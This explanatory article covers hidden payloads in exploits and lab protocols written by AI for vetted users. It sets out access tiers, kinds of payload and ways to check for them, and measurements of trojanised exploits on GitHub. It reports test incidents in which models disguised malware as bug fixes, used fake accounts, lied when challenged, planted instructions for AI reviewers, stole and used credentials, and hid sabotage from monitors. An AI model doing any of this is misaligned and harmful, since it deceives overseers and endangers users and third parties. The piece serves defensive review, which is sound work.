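# Hidden payloads in exploit code and laboratory protocols that a user asked an AI to write

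## Dangerous code and protocols that users are allowed to request

A hidden payload is an undisclosed function in AI-written work that the user did not request and that works against the user or someone else. Hidden payloads have become a practical concern because the leading AI developers now let some customers request output that would look malicious in other contexts. A penetration tester, whom an organisation pays to break into its own systems, can ask a model for a working attack program. A biologist can ask for help with research that the same developer's public model refuses to discuss. Whoever receives the output has to decide whether to run the code or carry out the protocol. The developer's permission covers what the user requested, but it does not ensure that the output contains nothing else.

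The concern is greatest with a scheming model, which appears to cooperate while covertly pursuing aims that its developer and user do not share. Such a model could hide a payload unusually well in code that everyone expects to look dangerous. The output is worth checking even if today's models do not scheme, because a hidden payload can also get in through other people's software.

### Why exploits and protocols have to work

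A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its designers meant to prevent, such as reading another customer's records or running commands without a password. A proof-of-concept exploit is code that shows an attacker could use a known flaw against a system. The mildest ones only do something harmless to show that they worked, traditionally opening the calculator program on the target machine. Others give whoever runs them a working command line on that machine.

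Defenders want working exploits because the alternative is mostly guesswork. A vulnerability scanner often reads only a program's version number and reports every flaw on record for that version, including flaws in features the organisation has switched off. Running an exploit against a test copy of the system gives much better evidence of whether a flaw can be exploited. Defenders can also run the exploit again after the repair to check that the repair holds, and run it while the monitoring team watches to check that their alarms go off. An exploit that fails on a vulnerable machine can be worse than none, because the tester may record the machine as safe.

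Defenders also have many vulnerabilities to test, and must decide which to fix first. Organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving its strongest models to defenders of important software, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

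A laboratory protocol is the written procedure for an experiment. It lists the materials, quantities, temperatures, times and order of steps, and a good one includes controls that show whether the experiment worked. The Bradford assay, for example, is a routine way to measure how much protein a solution contains. The worker prepares solutions with known amounts of protein, then adds a dye to them and to the unknown sample. The dye turns blue as it binds to protein, and after a few minutes the worker measures how much light each tube absorbs. The worker plots a curve from the known solutions and uses it to estimate the protein in the unknown sample. If the protocol gives one wrong dilution factor, the tubes still turn blue and the curve still looks normal, but the answer may be off by a factor of two or ten.

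Anthropic advertises its Claude models for research uses that include writing protocols, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Launches Claude for Life Sciences with Benchling, PubMed Integration*. Reading a protocol is a weak way to test it. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the company's head of life sciences, said in a Reuters interview carried in Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* that the final test in biology is still real lab work. Lab work takes materials and sometimes weeks, so a mistake in a protocol can show up long after someone accepted the text.

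### The access tiers in late 2026

Most people cannot get a complete exploit from a frontier model. The usual reason, given in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), is that the ability that helps a security team find and fix a flaw also helps a criminal exploit it. Anthropic's general models therefore block most cybersecurity work, though the restrictions change from release to release. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1, a general model, is allowed to look for vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them.

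The same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, as Wybitul (2025) described in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. The text of the request is poor evidence of the user's identity or purpose, since an attacker can invent a respectable reason for asking. A filter that blocks by content will therefore turn away some honest users and let some dishonest ones through, wherever the developer draws the line. Wybitul proposed sorting a model's outputs into risk categories and releasing each category only to people with matching credentials. For example, a user might need to be affiliated with a recognised research facility to get an answer about viral surface proteins.

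The commercial programmes work in a similar way. A vetted user is a person or organisation whose identity and purpose a provider has checked before relaxing its safeguards. An access tier is the degree to which the provider relaxes them for a class of vetted users. The details change almost monthly. Anthropic's programme for security work had one tier until October 2026. It now has three, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out as follows.

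| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks, development of offensive tools and exploits | Organisations only | Up to 75 |
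| Specialized Access | Authorised attack testing of critical infrastructure, research into the highest-severity techniques | Organisations only | Up to 25 |

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as flight operating systems, power grids and transfers between banks, and Anthropic and the US government review each applicant together. In every tier, Anthropic still bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a service to knock it offline), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. Help Net Security reports that real-time blocks on deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems also remain under Red Team Access.

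Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 5.5 model with five attempts at each of ten multi-stage attack scenarios, and the results varied greatly by access tier. Without programme access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they intervened at some point in 46 attempts, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked nothing, and the model completed 34. The set of scenarios was small and consisted of attack operations, so the 46 blocks are weak evidence of how often an ordinary defender would be interrupted. The absence of any blocks under Red Team Access is more informative.

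Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Vetting a user therefore changes what the model may provide without changing the model's aims, whatever those are.

Approval for cybersecurity work does not lift Anthropic's biology safeguards in any tier, so biology work needs separate approval. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the public Fable models still blocked professional biology and drug-development queries in August 2026, and the company was setting up an access programme for life scientists with the US government. Researchers can now apply for the advanced biology capabilities of Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of OpenAI's services to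 select institutions that have service agreements with the company, after a review of their biosafety and security controls.

OpenAI has two tiers for security work, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for sorting vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that patches work. Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions that are not currently open to applications.

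The two tiers also cover different models. Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, but the newest pair, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. On GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models, Blue users get fewer refusals only inside a workspace that OpenAI has approved for Red. Red organisations can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, but need further approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber. After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak, and the request has to be sent with it enabled. Both tiers cover only systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test, and some safeguards can still apply under Red.

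### What counts as a hidden payload

Requested harm is the dangerous function that a vetted user asked for and is allowed to have. A hidden payload is in the same output and meets three conditions: the user did not request it, nobody disclosed it, and it goes against the interests of the user or a third party. "Requested" includes whatever the stated task needs, even if the user did not mention it. For example, a tester who asks for an exploit against a web server has implicitly asked for code that connects to that server.

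Four cases show where the definition holds and where it strains.

Suppose first that a tester asks for an exploit that ends in a reverse shell, a program that runs on the target machine, connects to the tester's machine and gives the tester a command line on the target. A connection that running code opens to an outside machine is called a callback. An unexplained callback is cause for alarm in most software, but this one is requested harm because the tester asked for it. The request covers only that connection. If the same code also opened a shell to a second address that the tester didn't know about, the second connection would meet all three conditions, even though it works the same way as the first.

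An accidental bug is harder to classify, but it is a defect rather than a hidden payload. For example, a memory error in an exploit might crash a service that the exploit should only have probed. The bug resembles a hidden payload because nobody requested or mentioned the crash, and it harms the service's owner. However, it doesn't meet the second condition, because withholding something, in the ordinary sense, requires knowing about it, and nobody knew about the bug.

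A weakened step is a part of the output deliberately made to fail or underperform while looking correct. It counts as a hidden payload even though it takes something away. Whether a flaw is a weakened step or an honest mistake depends on how it came about, but the user sees only the flaw, and the two can look identical. The user should reject the code in either case. The cause matters afterwards, because a mistake calls for a repair, while sabotage casts doubt on everything else from the same source.

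An undisclosed telemetry call is not a hidden payload if it is harmless. Telemetry is usage data that a program sends back to its maker, such as a short message that version 2.1 has started. If the model includes such a call without mentioning it, the first two conditions hold, but the third does not, because we assume the call is harmless. Whether it is depends on facts that the code does not contain. A message that is harmless when sent from a laptop at home may reveal to an outsider which machine is running which tool when sent from inside a client's network during a penetration test. It is therefore safer to treat every undisclosed connection as a finding and decide later whether it is harmless.

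The last case is a malicious dependency that the model picked by mistake. Programmers build on ready-made packages, called dependencies, from public collections. Attackers add malicious packages to these collections, often under names one letter away from a popular one. A model that picks such a package by mistake has concealed nothing, and may even have listed it by name at the top of the file. But when the user runs the code, it also runs the attacker's function, which the user neither asked for nor knows about. The output meets all three conditions for a hidden payload, but the package's author did the hiding and the model is not scheming.

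A scheming model is one possible origin of a hidden payload, though the two are easy to confuse. A user who has a suspicious program can establish a good deal about any hidden payload in it, but usually very little about whether a scheming model put it there.

### Why a harm filter cannot find it

A safety filter normally sorts output by whether it is harmful. When a vetted user requests an exploit, the output is harmful, and the provider has agreed to that in advance. It is then more useful to check whether the output contains anything the user did not ask for.

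Access control of the kind Wybitul proposed does not address hidden payloads. In that scheme, a classifier assigns each output to a category, such as advanced cybersecurity, and the system checks whether the user has clearance for it. An exploit with an extra callback falls into the same category as one without, so the user is cleared for both. Wybitul envisaged uninterrupted access for verified users, with logging in the background. The bans that remain in Anthropic's upper tiers do not help much either, because they cover conspicuous things like ransomware and mass deletion, which look nothing like one extra connection in a program designed to make connections.

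Providers designed these rules to guard against malicious users, not hidden payloads. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the risk is greatest when people have direct access to a model, because a malicious actor can try to steer it, and much lower in products that deliver only a fixed result, such as a patch. In the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, nearly all the reasons for rejecting an organisation concern the applicant: what work it does, whether Anthropic can confirm its identity, where it operates and whom its work ultimately serves. These concerns are reasonable, but they don't address whether a given program does only what its user wanted. A few of the rules do help, though not by design. For example, Red Team Access requires controls on outbound network traffic, which might stop an unexpected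 callback.

So the people who receive the output have to check it. Under Anthropic's rules, a security firm that uses Claude on a customer's behalf may deliver only finished work that its own staff have reviewed, and the customer never sees what the model wrote. Those staff have a harder job than reviewers of ordinary code. A function that reads stored passwords stands out in a payroll program, but an exploit may be written to read them, so a second such function looks like part of the requested work.

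They also need something to compare the output with, and the request often has too little detail for that. "Write an exploit for this flaw and test it on the staging server" doesn't specify which files the code may read, which addresses it may contact or what it should leave behind when it finishes. The model legitimately has to decide these things, so an unwanted choice can look like an ordinary way of filling in a detail the user left out.

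A protocol with a hidden payload may contain nothing extra. Someone who asks for a protein assay expects a dilution step, and the only thing wrong may be a number in that step. A reviewer comparing the protocol with the request therefore has to check that it does everything the user asked for, as well as look for additions.

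## What a scheming model could add, and what models have been seen to do

A reviewer checking for unannounced additions or flaws can look for four kinds of payload that a scheming model could use: a callback, credential theft, help for self-exfiltration, and a weakened step. There seems to be no public case of a model hiding any of these in an exploit that its own user requested. But models have tried to pass malicious code to other people, most seriously during a British government test in July 2026.

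### Four kinds of payload

A model normally has no further contact with its code once the user has copied it elsewhere. A callback, which is code that connects to an outside address, would let the model reach the machine where the code runs after its part in the work was over. The code could report what it finds and fetch new instructions if something were listening at that address, such as a server the model set up during an earlier task with internet access. This would harm the machine's owner first, then the owners of any network the machine can reach. Because the connection has to leave the machine, a record of network traffic will show the attempt and its destination even if encryption hides the contents. However, a dormant payload, which acts only when some condition is met, leaves no such record on a run where it stays inactive. Blocking every outbound connection the task does not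 need is therefore safer than relying on watching for odd ones.

Credentials are passwords, access keys and similar secrets that prove who someone is. With stolen credentials, a model or anyone working with it could log in as the tester long after the tester deleted the exploit. The harm extends to every client whose keys were on the tester's machine. To steal credentials, the program has to read a file or memory that holds them, and they then have to leave the machine or be used from it. An exploit may legitimately read credentials on the target, so the reviewer has to check which machine it reads them from. The simplest protection is to run the code on a machine that holds no real credentials.

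Models have already taken credentials that nobody gave them. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, had used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags. The flagged behavior included extracting a service credential and using it to read Slack messages. The rate of serious flags was low, and neither example shows that the model had a purpose of its own.

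Self-exfiltration is a model copying its own weights, or what it needs to keep running, to a place outside its operator's control. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as very large files in the provider's data centres, so an exploit on a tester's laptop could not copy them directly. It could still help by obtaining, for instance, a login at a company that hosts the model, or computing power on unmonitored machines. If the model then exfiltrated itself, its developer would lose control of it, and the attack would have gone through the testing firm. A transfer of the weights would be hard to miss on a monitored network, but a stolen login leaves no more trace than any other credential theft. The tester can defend against it in the same way, by blocking outbound connections and keeping real credentials off the machine.

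A model could also deliberately weaken a step, which requires no network connection or stolen file. An exploit written to fail makes a vulnerable system look safe, and the flaw stays open to anyone who knows about it, possibly including the model. This harms the client and its customers. In a laboratory, the researchers lose time and materials, and people who rely on the result may be misled. A model's motive is harder to see in the laboratory case. It might want to spoil research that served an end it opposed, but it would gain very little from spoiling a routine protein assay, so a bad dilution factor is much more likely to be an honest mistake. The only trace of a weakened step is a wrong result, which nobody will notice without knowing the right one. The countermeasure is a known-answer test, such as running the exploit against a machine known to be vulnerable, or including in the assay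 a sample whose protein content someone else has already measured.

A written protocol contains no code, so the only payload it can carry is a weakened step. If the protocol comes with a data analysis script or an instruction file for a pipetting robot, that code can carry the other payloads too.

A security tester's machine is a good place for a payload because it may hold keys to several clients' systems, maps of their networks and lists of unrepaired flaws. Testers also tend to switch off antivirus software that would delete their tools, and a client's monitoring team may ignore strange traffic during an agreed test. A laboratory is also a valuable target because workers copy protocols from one another and use them for years, so one bad step can spread. Experiments also fail often enough that a failure arouses little suspicion.

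### The incident of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. One of its methods is the cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into to retrieve a protected piece of data called the flag. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran seven models a total of 122 times between 25 and 28 July 2026 to compare a new range with an existing one. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters for cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

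In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took action on the live internet that went beyond its task and targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, which harms a program's users by tampering with something the program is built from. Mythos 5 first tried the methods intended for the exercise and failed. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), it then found that a machine in the simulated network regularly connected to GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and misidentified a stranger's project there as the target's. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the code change the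 model offered to the project looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained a program for installing malware.

Mythos 5 then created a second account, posing as an independent reviewer, to vouch for the change. When another GitHub user called the code malicious, the model denied it, replaced the payload with a different version, and said publicly that it had corrected an accidental mistake. It also emailed the developers, pressing them to approve the change, and planted hidden instructions for any AI assistant that might review it.

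The project's maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it correctly opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than any technical barrier. It would have helped anyone in the maintainer's position to accept a second opinion only from someone whose identity was known, and to check a corrected version as if it were new.

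AISI discovered all this because, on the morning of 28 July, its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

Some of the other, less dramatic actions are relevant to callbacks. One agent, meaning a model working through a task on its own, publicly posted its GitHub credentials with instructions for other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a GitHub credential that another developer's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside companies that route internet traffic. It used one of those services to expose a server running inside the test environment. So models can already set up a server to receive a connection, and can leave credentials and instructions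 for each other to find. In both cases, the model's task gave it a reason to try.

AISI explained the behaviour as the agents trying to complete the exercise. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. These conditions don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI also could not say when the model understood that its actions were real. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes Mythos 5's reasoning during the attack: "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine". Elsewhere the model reasoned that the developers were part of the exercise.

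### The replays

In October AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of whether Mythos 5 had simply been confused. Both organizations replayed the incident in simulation, changed what the model knew, and checked whether it still attacked.

AISI gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would cause harm. Some versions of the summary stated plainly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attack, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on these experiments, found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real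 people. It commonly gave the invalid justification that the targets were simulated.

Mythos 5 also made bad arguments only for the conclusion that its targets were simulated, never that they were real. A model that was merely confused should sometimes make the opposite mistake. AISI called the pattern motivated reasoning, but added that a model's written reasoning alone cannot establish what caused its actions. AISI's experiments covered only cybersecurity tests, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was being tested.

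Anthropic's replays had more mixed results. In runs that started just before the attack, Mythos 5 went ahead 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time when researchers edited its notes to warn that real people could be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of runs, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic attributed this to momentum, meaning that after several steps the model took its own progress notes as evidence that its approach was sound.

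Timing may explain why the drop from 83% to 13% seems to conflict with AISI's finding that warnings made no difference. AISI's summaries described a plan the model had already begun, and Anthropic's warnings also did little at that stage. This gives a vetted user a reason to state limits at the start of a job, since a correction halfway through may come too late.

Mythos 5 behaved worse than most models, but it was not the only one to misbehave. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that three other models Anthropic tested from the same starting point attacked in between 0% and 13% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in models from several developers. Newer Claude models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations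 disagree about whether this was because training improved them or because they noticed the test. However, in September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) treats the episode as a failure of both the model and the test set-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic also said that the model had no aims of its own and stayed on its assigned task throughout.

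That last point limits what the incident can show about hidden payloads. Mythos 5 was able and willing to disguise malicious code as a bug fix, and willing to lie about it when challenged. But it directed the deception at outsiders while trying to deliver the flag AISI had asked for. The malicious code was never part of any output that AISI had requested and was going to use.

Even a vetted user has reason to worry about hidden payloads. Suppose a tester asks for an exploit against a well-defended server, and the only route the model finds runs through a supplier's system that the tester has no permission to touch. In trying too hard to help, the model might write an exploit that uses that route without telling the tester, which could get the tester into legal trouble with the supplier.

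### Evidence on models sabotaging their own users

AISI looked for sabotage of users more directly in an April 2026 study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It placed four Claude models in simulated jobs as research assistants inside AI companies. Some of the research would have threatened the continued operation of the model doing the work, which would give a scheming model a strong motive for sabotage. The suite had 297 scenarios. AI graders and human reviewers read the transcripts for signs of sabotage and found no case in which a model began to sabotage the research unprompted.

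This is the best available evidence that current models do not set out to cheat the people they work for, but it has limits. Even if the scenarios were a fair and independent sample of real work, finding no sabotage in 297 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. A firm that requests a thousand exploits a year would want a much lower rate. The scenarios were also not a fair sample, because all four models could reliably tell them from ordinary use when asked to, and a scheming model would have good reason to behave well in a test. AISI warned that it could not rule out such behaviour.

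The study's second experiment was less reassuring. AISI gave each model a task history in which a sabotage attempt had already begun, to see whether the model would continue it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. When the planted history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage in private while presenting its work as harmless in 65% of cases. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5–8%.

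The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* treats this disguise as a sign of scheming. That seems too strong, because the researchers had supplied the intention to sabotage, and a language model tends to continue in the manner of what comes before. The result does show that when Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it usually hid what it was doing. The test also resembles a common situation in security work. A tester who gives a model somebody else's exploit to adapt is asking it to continue unfinished work that may already contain a payload. Ideally, the model would point the payload out. Given the 7% figure, it might occasionally develop the payload further and say nothing.

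In September, Anthropic published a review of its own cyber tests. The company found four incidents, apart from AISI's, in which Claude models had broken into other people's real systems. In each case the prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install their dependencies. Fifteen real systems installed it. One leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but continued in most replays.

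Anthropic attributed the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to evade oversight, which supports the view that today's models are overzealous rather than disloyal. The finding doesn't extend to AISI's incident, which the review left out. In that incident, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

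In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September, the company conceded that it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs. One of its new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or serious recklessness, would have missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning was persuasive. A tester who asks a model to explain a suspicious line of code could be misled in the same way. The explanation may help the tester decide where to look, but the code's behaviour is better evidence.

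For the review, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude read the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no other case as severe as the four. The search was for models that had reached real systems during testing and training, so it could easily miss a payload that begins to act only after a customer has copied the code to another machine. The lack of a public case of that kind is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred. Few users check exploits closely enough to notice a hidden payload, and those who do may not be able to tell it from a mistake.

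### Whether mistakes and poisoned packages are the larger risk

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think that scheming is the wrong thing to worry about. Mistakes in AI-written code are common, while sabotage of a user's exploit is so far hypothetical. Poisoned packages are a known danger that requires no assumptions about a model's aims, and the PyPI incident shows how readily real systems install one. Exploits that only appear to work could also result from ordinary cheating on tests. In July, AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model under pressure to pass a test may write an exploit that passes without working, which leaves the tester with much the same result as a deliberately weakened step.

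The sceptic is almost certainly right about how often this happens. A firm with only a few hours for checking should start with the list of dependencies and a known-answer test.

The case for also checking for hidden payloads rests mostly on how much harm one could do and how little extra work the checks require. A payload on a tester's machine could expose many clients at once, and since July it has no longer been in doubt that models have the relevant ability. Nobody can usefully estimate how likely a model is to use that ability against its own user. But most of the protection requires nothing extra, because blocking outbound connections stops callbacks from a poisoned package as well as from a payload written by a model, and a known-answer test catches a weakened step whether or not it was intentional.

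The two views lead to different advice about how far to trust the model's help with the checking. If the only danger is error, it is reasonable to let the model write its own tests and explain its own code, since an honest model will often find its own mistakes. If the model might be scheming, its tests and explanations are suspect too, and somebody else has to supply at least some of them. This takes more work, which seems justified for code that will run near client credentials or on a client's live systems, but probably not for a harmless demonstration on a machine with no network connection.

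Independent checks can also catch a payload that a person wrote. Models learn from public code and can be asked to adapt it, and some publicly shared exploits are trojanised, meaning they attack whoever runs them.

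## Trojanised exploits written by people, and why malware scanners misjudge them

Attackers were hiding malware in exploits long before AI models could write either. They post these trojanised exploits on public sites for security testers to download and run. They are the best available evidence on how to find a hidden payload in AI-written code, because in both cases the reviewer has to tell the payload apart from the attack the code is expected to contain. Researchers have also had enough human-written examples to measure how well the usual checks work.

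Metasploit, a widely used penetration-testing toolkit, and Exploit-DB, a public archive, check the exploits they publish, but many flaws have no exploit in either, so testers get them from GitHub. Anyone can post there, and nobody checks that an exploit works as described. Attackers also take advantage of the days after a serious flaw is announced, when testers badly want an exploit and have little time to read one. According to the Exploit Intelligence Platform, an online catalogue of exploits, trojanised ones tend to appear within days of the announcement.

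The practice is still common. ThaiCERT's *New WebRAT Malware Campaign Disguises Itself as Fake Vulnerability Exploit Code* (2025) describes fake exploits that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and could spy through the victim's webcam. In November 2026, fake security tools on GitHub infected more than 2,000 PCs, according to Paganini's *Fake GitHub Security Tools Infect Over 2,000 PCs With Malware* (2026).

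### How common trojanised exploits are

*SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025) was the first large measurement. The researchers searched GitHub three times between 2022 and 2024 for exploits of flaws catalogued from 2016 onwards, and collected 92,602 repositories (project folders). Removing duplicates left 20,423, and the researchers estimate that about 2.5% of these are malicious.

The researchers could not read 20,000 repositories by hand, so they built a tool, also called SecurePoC, that searches for features common in the trojanised exploits they already knew. It looks for numeric internet addresses and web addresses written into the code, binaries (compiled programs that a person cannot read directly), and text encoded in hexadecimal or base64, which can disguise a command. A public address fixed in the code is suspicious because an exploit's author cannot know which system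 a stranger will test. None of these features proves malice, so an analyst still has to judge each case. The tool greatly reduces how much the analyst has to read, since the median repository had 414 lines of code but only two items to check.

Some repositories were too large or too slow to process. The tool processed the other 19,761 and found a binary or a web address in 4,839 of them. The researchers drew a random sample of 367 flagged repositories, of which 312 contained binaries or web addresses. They submitted these binaries and addresses to VirusTotal, a service that checks files and addresses against dozens of antivirus products and blocklists. VirusTotal flagged something in 101 of the 312 repositories. An analyst with more than eight years' experience reviewed the flags by hand and confirmed malicious content in 33 repositories, or about 10.5% of the 312. At that rate, 508 of the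 4,839 repositories would contain malicious content, which is 2.5% of the whole collection.

The estimate is rough because it rests on 33 confirmed cases, and sampling error alone would allow anything from about 1.8% to 3.4%. El Yadmani and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound, because the analyst did not review binaries and web addresses that VirusTotal had passed, and the estimate leaves out numeric addresses and encoded text. Some old payloads may also have gone undetected because the servers they contacted had since shut down. On the other hand, a single analyst made the judgements, and the researchers' examples of malicious exploits include some that only mock people for running code they have not read.

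To look for malicious exploits that their tool had missed, the researchers had the analyst check 100 randomly chosen repositories that it had not flagged. Three contained encoded material that the tool should have detected, but none of the 100 was malicious. This is reassuring, but a sample of 100 cannot rule out a malicious rate of up to about 3%. Across the nearly 14,000 unflagged repositories, that rate would mean about 400 more malicious ones, nearly doubling the estimate.

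The Exploit Intelligence Platform found a much lower rate. It used an AI model to examine more than 70,000 exploits, and reports dozens of confirmed trojans and hundreds of suspicious repositories. Even a hundred trojans would be only 0.14% of that collection. The two projects use different criteria for confirming a trojan, and their collections may also differ in content. The platform has not published a test of how many trojans its model misses, so the 2.5% figure seems the better estimate of how often a tester would have encountered trojans on GitHub in those years.

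One of the platform's examples shows how hard it is to count trojanised exploits. The platform classifies a short script as a trojan because it installs a lasting backdoor and then deletes itself. The script was posted as an exploit for a flaw in Palo Alto firewalls, and the backdoor only makes sense on the firewall, so it is unclear whether the script attacks the tester at all. The backdoor would be harm the tester requested if they had asked for one that survives a restart, but it would be a hidden payload in a client's firewall if they had asked only for proof that the flaw exists.

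### What the malware scanner got wrong

The sample also shows how poorly malware scanners cope with exploits. VirusTotal flagged 281 items, and the analyst confirmed 43 of them.

| Item | Examined | Flagged by VirusTotal | Confirmed by the analyst | Share of flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binaries | 375 | 172 | 16 | 9% |
| Web addresses | 1,680 | 109 | 27 | 25% |
| Total | 2,055 | 281 | 43 | 15% |

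The other 85% were probably false alarms. The analyst confirmed a binary as malicious only on firm evidence, such as contact with a known malicious server or a report from another reliable source. Some of the unconfirmed binaries may have been malicious without leaving such evidence.

Malware scanners misjudge exploits mostly because they flag the harm that the tester wants. Antivirus products recognise malware by its resemblance to known malicious files, or by behaviour such as opening a remote command line or gaining administrator rights. A working exploit is meant to do these things. Some repositories also include standard attack tools, such as Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows machines. A scanner is correct to flag such a file as dangerous, but the tester already knew that.

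The difference between the table's two rows fits this explanation. An exploit has to contain attack code, but it seldom needs a fixed web address, because the user supplies the target. A flagged address is therefore less likely to be part of the requested harm, and flags on addresses were right almost three times as often as flags on binaries.

A VirusTotal flag was weak evidence that a binary was malicious. VirusTotal flagged about 43% of the binaries that the analyst did not confirm as malicious. Even if it also caught every malicious one, which nobody checked, a flag would only raise the chance that a binary was malicious from about 4% to 9%. Across the whole collection, VirusTotal and AbuseIPDB, a database of reported internet addresses, flagged something in 1,973 repositories, nearly four times as many as the researchers estimate to be malicious.

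False alarms at this rate are themselves harmful, because a tester who gets warnings on every good exploit will stop reading them. The tester should read what each warning names and check whether the request explains it, rather than count the warnings. If the exploit is meant to open a remote command line, a warning about one is expected, but a warning about a cryptocurrency miner in the same file would be a reason to stop, since no tester asks for a miner.

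Scanners also miss malware. Help Net Security's *AI developers targeted via trojanized GitHub repositories* (2026) describes a campaign that copied well-known AI projects and divided the malware among four files. The security company Netskope found that none of the files raised an alert alone, because automated scanners tend to check files one at a time. Examining all the files together, as one program, counters this. For exploits, missing malware may be a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm, because the tester is likely to act on the clean result.

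### MUT-1244

In December 2024, the monitoring and security software company Datadog exposed an unidentified attacker it calls MUT-1244. Datadog Security Labs' *Getting a taste of your own medicine* (2024) describes how the attacker emailed academics a fake system update and posted 49 trojanised repositories on GitHub, many of them exploits for known flaws. Both routes installed the same malware, which mined cryptocurrency on the victim's machine and copied private keys, cloud credentials and other files to a file-sharing service.

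The attacker hid the payload in four ways. Some repositories contained a real and probably working exploit, with the payload in the middle of a 45,000-line configuration file that seemed to be part of the build process. In others, the payload was inside a file such as a PDF, and the fake exploit extracted and ran it. A third group contained copies of real exploits with an encoded block inserted. The rest had nothing malicious in their own files but listed a malicious package as a dependency.

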